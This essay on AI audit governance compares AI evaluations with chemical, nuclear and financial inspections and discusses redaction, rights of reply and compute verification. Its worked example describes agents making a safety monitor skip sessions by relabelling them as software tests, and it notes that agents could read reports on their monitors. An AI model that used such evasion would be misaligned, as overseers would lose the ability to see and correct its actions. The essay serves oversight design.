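4. AI developers don't differ from other inspected parties in any way that would stop the rules from working.

If all four are true, AI audits should adopt the rules.

The record mostly supports the claims about inspectorates. Governments do rely on OPCW and IAEA findings, and investors rely on audited accounts, but outside pressure also helped inspectors and auditors gain access. China opened its audit papers under threat of delisting, and chemical firms accepted inspectors partly to keep their exports. AI audits clearly face the same conflict, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in November. The last premise is the most doubtful, because AI developers differ from a plant like Eastmere in several ways that affect which rules would work.

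### No tanks to weigh

An inspector at Eastmere can measure what is in the tanks. Nuclear safeguards also depend on measurable quantities, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" without an equivalent would copy the institution but lack the basis for its findings. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but in a data centre they would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says their methods don't yet yield evidence that all experts would accept.

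To be equally credible, an AI audit has to publish more of its method than a chemical inspection does. Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model by wording their questions differently, so a reader needs to know how they tested it. A reader can accept a chemist's figure for the weight of a tank without such details, because a second chemist who weighed it would agree. The audit's method may be exactly what the developer wants to remove from the published report.

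However, prison inspectors can't measure ill-treatment either, and financial auditors have to judge whether a customer will ever pay. Readers trust their reports because the inspectors and auditors are independent and explain how they reached their conclusions, and because the PCAOB checks the auditors. AI audits therefore have more to learn from prison visits and audit law than from the IAEA, even though the IAEA is the model writers on international AI governance cite most often.

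### A company that can decline the next visit

A government can compel a company more easily than any international body can compel a state. The IAEA works with the consent of its member states and can't enforce its findings alone, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. A law on AI audits could therefore give auditors stronger powers than the OPCW has. Unlike Eastmere, the developer could also reply in its own name without relying on a ministry.

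Most audits of AI developers are still voluntary, so a developer that dislikes one report can decline the next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, also points out that if a developer chooses when to hold a review, it may pick a time when it expects a good result.

Voluntary access also makes refusals harder to interpret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditing standards require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for presuming a violation when a party won't cooperate. Under such a rule, though, a developer that granted nine requests for access and refused a tenth could look worse than a competitor that had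 never let auditors in. The rule is fair only if readers of audit reports think even less of the competitor, and publishing a list of unaudited developers would help them do so.

Private evaluators also can't promise as much secrecy as an international inspectorate, whose staff have immunity from most courts. Charnock and colleagues note that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest requiring evaluators to warn the developer of any such demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential, but a contract can't override the court. A developer that faces lawsuits therefore has reason to worry about what evaluators write down, even if it trusts them.

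### Findings that go out of date

Last year's report on Eastmere would still be useful because a chemical plant changes slowly, but AI systems change much faster. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR told Anthropic about a fault that left some of its agents unmonitored, the company fixed it within a day. A report delayed 30 days for comments would describe a fault that no longer existed, and might miss one that a later update had introduced.

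Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding name the model version, safety settings and uses it covers, and that it lapse or lose its standing when any of these changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. Charnock and colleagues instead propose keeping evaluators inside the company continuously and having them publish reports at least quarterly. The PCAOB's 12-month grace period would work poorly with that schedule because it would span at least four reports.

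Fast change also makes disclosure easier. A description of a weakness is much less useful to an attacker once the developer has repaired it, so most redactions of this kind could lapse within months. Redactions of instructions for making a weapon are the exception.

### Attackers, rivals and investors

A report on a chatbot's safeguards could help anyone with an internet connection get around them, whereas a thief who used a report on Eastmere to find the most toxic stock would still have to get past the guards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government, separates three kinds of reader. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to repair it. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive results under controls. The public should get a general description that doesn't reveal the technique. This is close to the older distinction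 between circulation and publication, which carries over easily to AI audits. But these audits may also have a new kind of reader, because an AI agent that can search the internet might find a public report on the system that monitors it.

AI evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If the questions become public or reach the developer, they can end up in the next model's training data, and a good score then means little. ISED advises evaluators to withhold a large proportion of their questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. The OPCW's inspectors need such a rule less, since a tank holds the same amount whether or not the plant knows how they will measure it. The right of comment would have to change to keep the questions secret. For example, evaluators could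 show the developer a random sample of the questions behind a disputed score and then stop using the questions they had shown.

Rivals already pose a problem on the OPCW's Executive Council. In AI audits, the evaluator may also work for several competing developers, and it can't forget what it learned from each. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They cite the rule that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. They argue that, with strict enough rules, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to go straight to a competitor. A waiting period deals well with changes of job, but it doesn't cover an evaluator that finishes auditing one developer and starts auditing another a month later.

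Investors may also react to an audit, and Brundage and colleagues mention that an auditor might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after an honest report. They favour carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

The IMF lets governments delete market-sensitive passages, but that rule would do harm in audits of AI developers. A panic can ruin a sound bank, so deleting a frank remark may prevent damage that the facts don't justify. If a developer's shares fall because its safeguards are poor, investors are responding to accurate information. The likely effect on the share price is a reason to publish the report to everyone at the same moment and to stop early readers from trading, but not to change the text.

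### Reporting on evidence that stays private

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the public doesn't learn that a review took place. At the next, a bare statement gives the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review. A summary report adds the main findings and recommendations, the access that evaluators had and the limits they met. A detailed report also gives the methods, evidence and reasoning. More detail lets outsiders judge the work better, but it takes longer to check for secrets and may put developers off. With a bare statement, readers may assume that a developer follows good practice just because it was reviewed.

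The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report before publication and could ask for redactions on narrow grounds, similar to those Amodei proposed, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions.

Most of this is familiar from older inspections, but the proposal would also require the developer to respond in public. The developer would have to say which recommendations it will adopt and by when, give reasons for declining the others, and report on its progress. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, so it would be harder for a finding to stay with the team it criticises. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body and, as the system matured, to a government body if the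 company still failed to act.

The paper also considers an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but developers would be most likely to block the worst findings. Readers could at least see from the dates that a report was missing, which they couldn't do with the silent exit in METR's pilot. They still wouldn't learn what had gone wrong, and they would be as suspicious of a company that left to protect a real secret as of one that left to hide a failure.

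Charnock and colleagues conclude that reporting needs guarantees that developers can't block findings. An exit clause may be defensible in a first trial, when neither side knows how the other will behave, but in a regular audit it would give the developer a right of consent.

Brundage and colleagues focus on how an outsider can trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. They propose grading every audit from 1 to 4 by how much assurance it gives. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at level 4. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Publishing the grade would reveal no secret and would stop readers from treating a quick test and a deep investigation as equally reliable.

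If the company publishes only a summary, the auditor would attest that the summary is fair. The auditor would also document the work well enough for another auditor, with the unredacted report and the same access, to repeat its key steps. The public couldn't check the evidence, but it would know that someone else could. That is reassuring only if someone occasionally checks it, which is one reason the paper proposes an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB.

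Much of the information missing from AI evaluation reports isn't secret. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside bodies, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered various topics. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. METR's more recent reports give much more detail about these arrangements. A developer can usually disclose whom it paid without revealing how it trains a model, so trade secrecy doesn't explain these gaps well. A list of compulsory contents, like the one in the test-ban treaty, would fill them.

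Managed access needs an equivalent too, and Goyal and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a substitute for the access an auditor requested is good enough. They plot the combinations of access, test queries and computing power that give an auditor the same accuracy. If two combinations lie on the same curve, the developer can refuse one and offer the other without making the audit less accurate. Researchers would have to draw the curves in advance for each kind of audit, which would require full access to comparable models.

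### Ideas from arms control

Other proposals concern a treaty on AI between states that don't trust each other. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The technical methods are meant to check how a state uses its chips without exposing its models, data or code, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a state determined to cheat.

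The sensors would support a kind of mass balance for computing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which gives 900,000 chip-days in a 90-day quarter. The developer declares 640,000 chip-days for training, 200,000 for serving customers and 50,000 for repairs and idle time, leaving 10,000 unexplained. As at Eastmere, inspectors could state publicly that they had accounted for all but about 1% of the computing, without publishing the figures behind that result.

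But a 1% gap may be enough to hide important work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the capacity of fewer than eight high-end chips. Eight chips running for the whole quarter would use 720 chip-days, so the gap could hide almost 14 such projects. The method could catch an undeclared training run on thousands of chips, but it would probably miss the research that leads up to one.

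Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research. Under one of them, an AI system would read all of a developer's code and tell inspectors only about apparent violations. This resembles the red and green lights once planned for sealed plutonium containers and has a similar weakness, because inspectors must be sure that the system runs every time and that nobody can trick it. It would also make a right of reply hard to use, since a developer whose innocent program was flagged might have no way to rebut the finding except by showing inspectors the code. Scher also cites the OPCW's challenge inspections as a model for international search warrants, but these have never been used, so there is no experience of how their rules work in practice.

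Other proposals aim to reduce the number of secrets inspectors might encounter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty on which Scher builds, would gather nearly all AI chips into declared and monitored facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. This builds managed access into the design of the site, and it costs least when done before construction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting with trial inspections of data centres, which would at least reveal practical problems before a treaty depended on such inspections.

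These ideas are most useful for questions with a numerical or yes-or-no answer, such as whether a state has trained a model above an agreed size. They help much less with the judgements that most company audits involve, for example whether a developer's safeguards work and whether it has described them honestly.

### An illustration: the monitor that misses 18% of sessions

The following example uses an invented developer, Calderbrook, and deadlines that don't come from any law or contract. The procedure combines the proposals of Charnock and Brundage with rules from older inspections.

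Calderbrook uses AI agents to write software and run experiments. A safety monitor reads session records and flags harmful behaviour. The company has said publicly that the monitor reads at least 95% of sessions. Embedded evaluators randomly sample 1,000 of the past quarter's 400,000 sessions and check whether each one appears in the monitor's log.

They find that an agent can make the monitor skip its session by changing a setting that labels the session as a software test. METR found a real flaw of this kind at Anthropic, where changing one setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitor.

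The procedure then runs as follows.

- On 7 June 2027, the evaluators give Calderbrook's safety staff their preliminary findings. The monitor seems to have missed 200 of the 1,000 sessions, or 20%. They explain the cause at once so that the company can start on a repair.
- On 8 June, the two sides meet. Calderbrook's engineers prove that a backup monitor had read 20 of the 200 sessions, and the evaluators correct the figure to 18%.
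- On 14 June, the company and its board receive the full draft.
- By 28 June, Calderbrook must submit its comments and any requests for redaction, with a ground for each. It asks the evaluators to remove the figure, the cause and the finding itself.
- On 30 June, the evaluators agree to remove the exact setting but refuse the other requests. Calderbrook takes both refusals to a referee whom the contract named before the audit began.
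- On 5 July, the evaluators test the company's repair on 500 new sessions. The monitor misses 20 of them, or 4%, because one team still uses the old software.
- On 9 July, the referee upholds both refusals.
- On 12 July, the company, the board and the regulator receive the final text. Calderbrook has until 15 July to finish its reply.
- On 19 July, the evaluators publish the report with the reply attached.

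The whole procedure takes six weeks, so it fits within a quarterly cycle.

The request to remove the finding is the easiest to refuse. Calderbrook calls its monitoring coverage commercially sensitive, but the company has already advertised that coverage, and the evaluators came to examine it. The finding is unfavourable, but that isn't a ground for redacting it.

The company has a better argument for withholding the 18% figure, because a hacker or a misbehaving agent could use it to estimate the risk of getting caught. But the figure alone wouldn't help them much. If they ran five harmful sessions without knowing which ones the monitor skips, the chance that it missed all five would be 0.18⁵, or roughly one in 5,000. Someone who knew which setting causes the misses could make the monitor miss every session, so the evaluators agreed to remove the description of that setting while one team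 remained exposed.

The figure also needs a margin of error. ISED recommends one for almost every evaluation and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Calderbrook's larger sample gives a narrower interval, from about 16% to 20%. Even the low end is more than three times the 5% maximum the company publicly claimed, so chance can't explain the shortfall. The report prints the later 4% beside the 18%, with the date of each test, to be fair to the company without hiding that the monitor had missed about 72,000 sessions in a single quarter.

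| Reader | First sees the findings | Figure | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | 7 June | Exact | Exact setting | Every sampled session |
| Board | 14 June | Exact | Exact setting | Full report, with session records on request |
| Regulator | 12 July | Exact | Exact setting | Full report, with session records readable at the company |
| Public | 19 July | 18%, with its margin of error, and 4% after the repair | "A labelling error" | Method and sample sizes, but no session records |

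The evaluators' redaction statement might read: "We removed one technical setting. It explains how some sessions went unmonitored but does not affect our estimate of how many did. We consider the redaction justified." The redaction would end on 18 October unless the evaluators found that the fault had still not been fixed.

If the contract had let Calderbrook redact any non-public information, as Anthropic could in November, it could have removed all three items, because nobody outside the company knew the true coverage. The public would then have had only the claim of 95% coverage.

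### Whether developers would still agree

The most serious objection is that companies will stop inviting evaluators if the terms become this strict. Charnock and colleagues take it seriously. Under a voluntary scheme, well-intentioned developers that take part risk lawsuits and bad publicity, while those that stay out avoid both.

Suppose five developers each have one serious fault. Under loose terms, all five stay in the scheme, but half the faults are left out of the published reports, so the public learns of two or three. Under strict terms, two developers leave, and the public learns of the other three faults. If the faults are equally serious, strict terms inform the public better whenever the share of developers that stay is larger than the share of findings that would be published under loose terms.

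This calculation makes strict terms look better than they are, for two reasons. First, the developers that leave are probably those with the most to hide. Second, a private review can get a fault repaired even if nobody publishes it, so when two developers leave, their faults may stay unrepaired as well as unpublished. A weak report may therefore be better than none for a first visit to a reluctant company.

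In the long term, refusing an audit should have more serious consequences. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of companies that want public contracts, especially in fields such as health and defence. A legal duty like the one in Illinois would go further. Developers also have their own reasons to accept scrutiny. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and an earlier audit might have cost it much less.

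### Slow referees and promotional replies

A referee could slow the process down. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes over redaction but don't say how long it should take. Calderbrook's referee needs only nine days because the contract names the person in advance and limits the decision to whether a passage meets one of the agreed grounds for redaction, not whether the monitor is any good.

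If the referee is late, the better default is to publish the rest of the report on time, mark the gap as disputed and restore the passage later if the developer loses. Holding back the whole report would let the developer gain from every delay, and including the disputed passage automatically might permanently expose a real secret. Finding a suitable referee may be harder than meeting the deadline, because few people understand these systems and many of them have worked for a developer.

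The last objection is that companies will use their annexed replies as advertisements. Calderbrook might write that the audit "confirms our industry-leading commitment to safety". A length limit would help a little. The form of reply that Charnock and colleagues propose would help more, because the company is asked to accept or decline each recommendation, name the person responsible and give a date. If Calderbrook promised to replace the last team's software by 30 September, the evaluators could report in October whether it had. The company could still put the slogan on its own website, but journalists could compare it with the 18% in the report.
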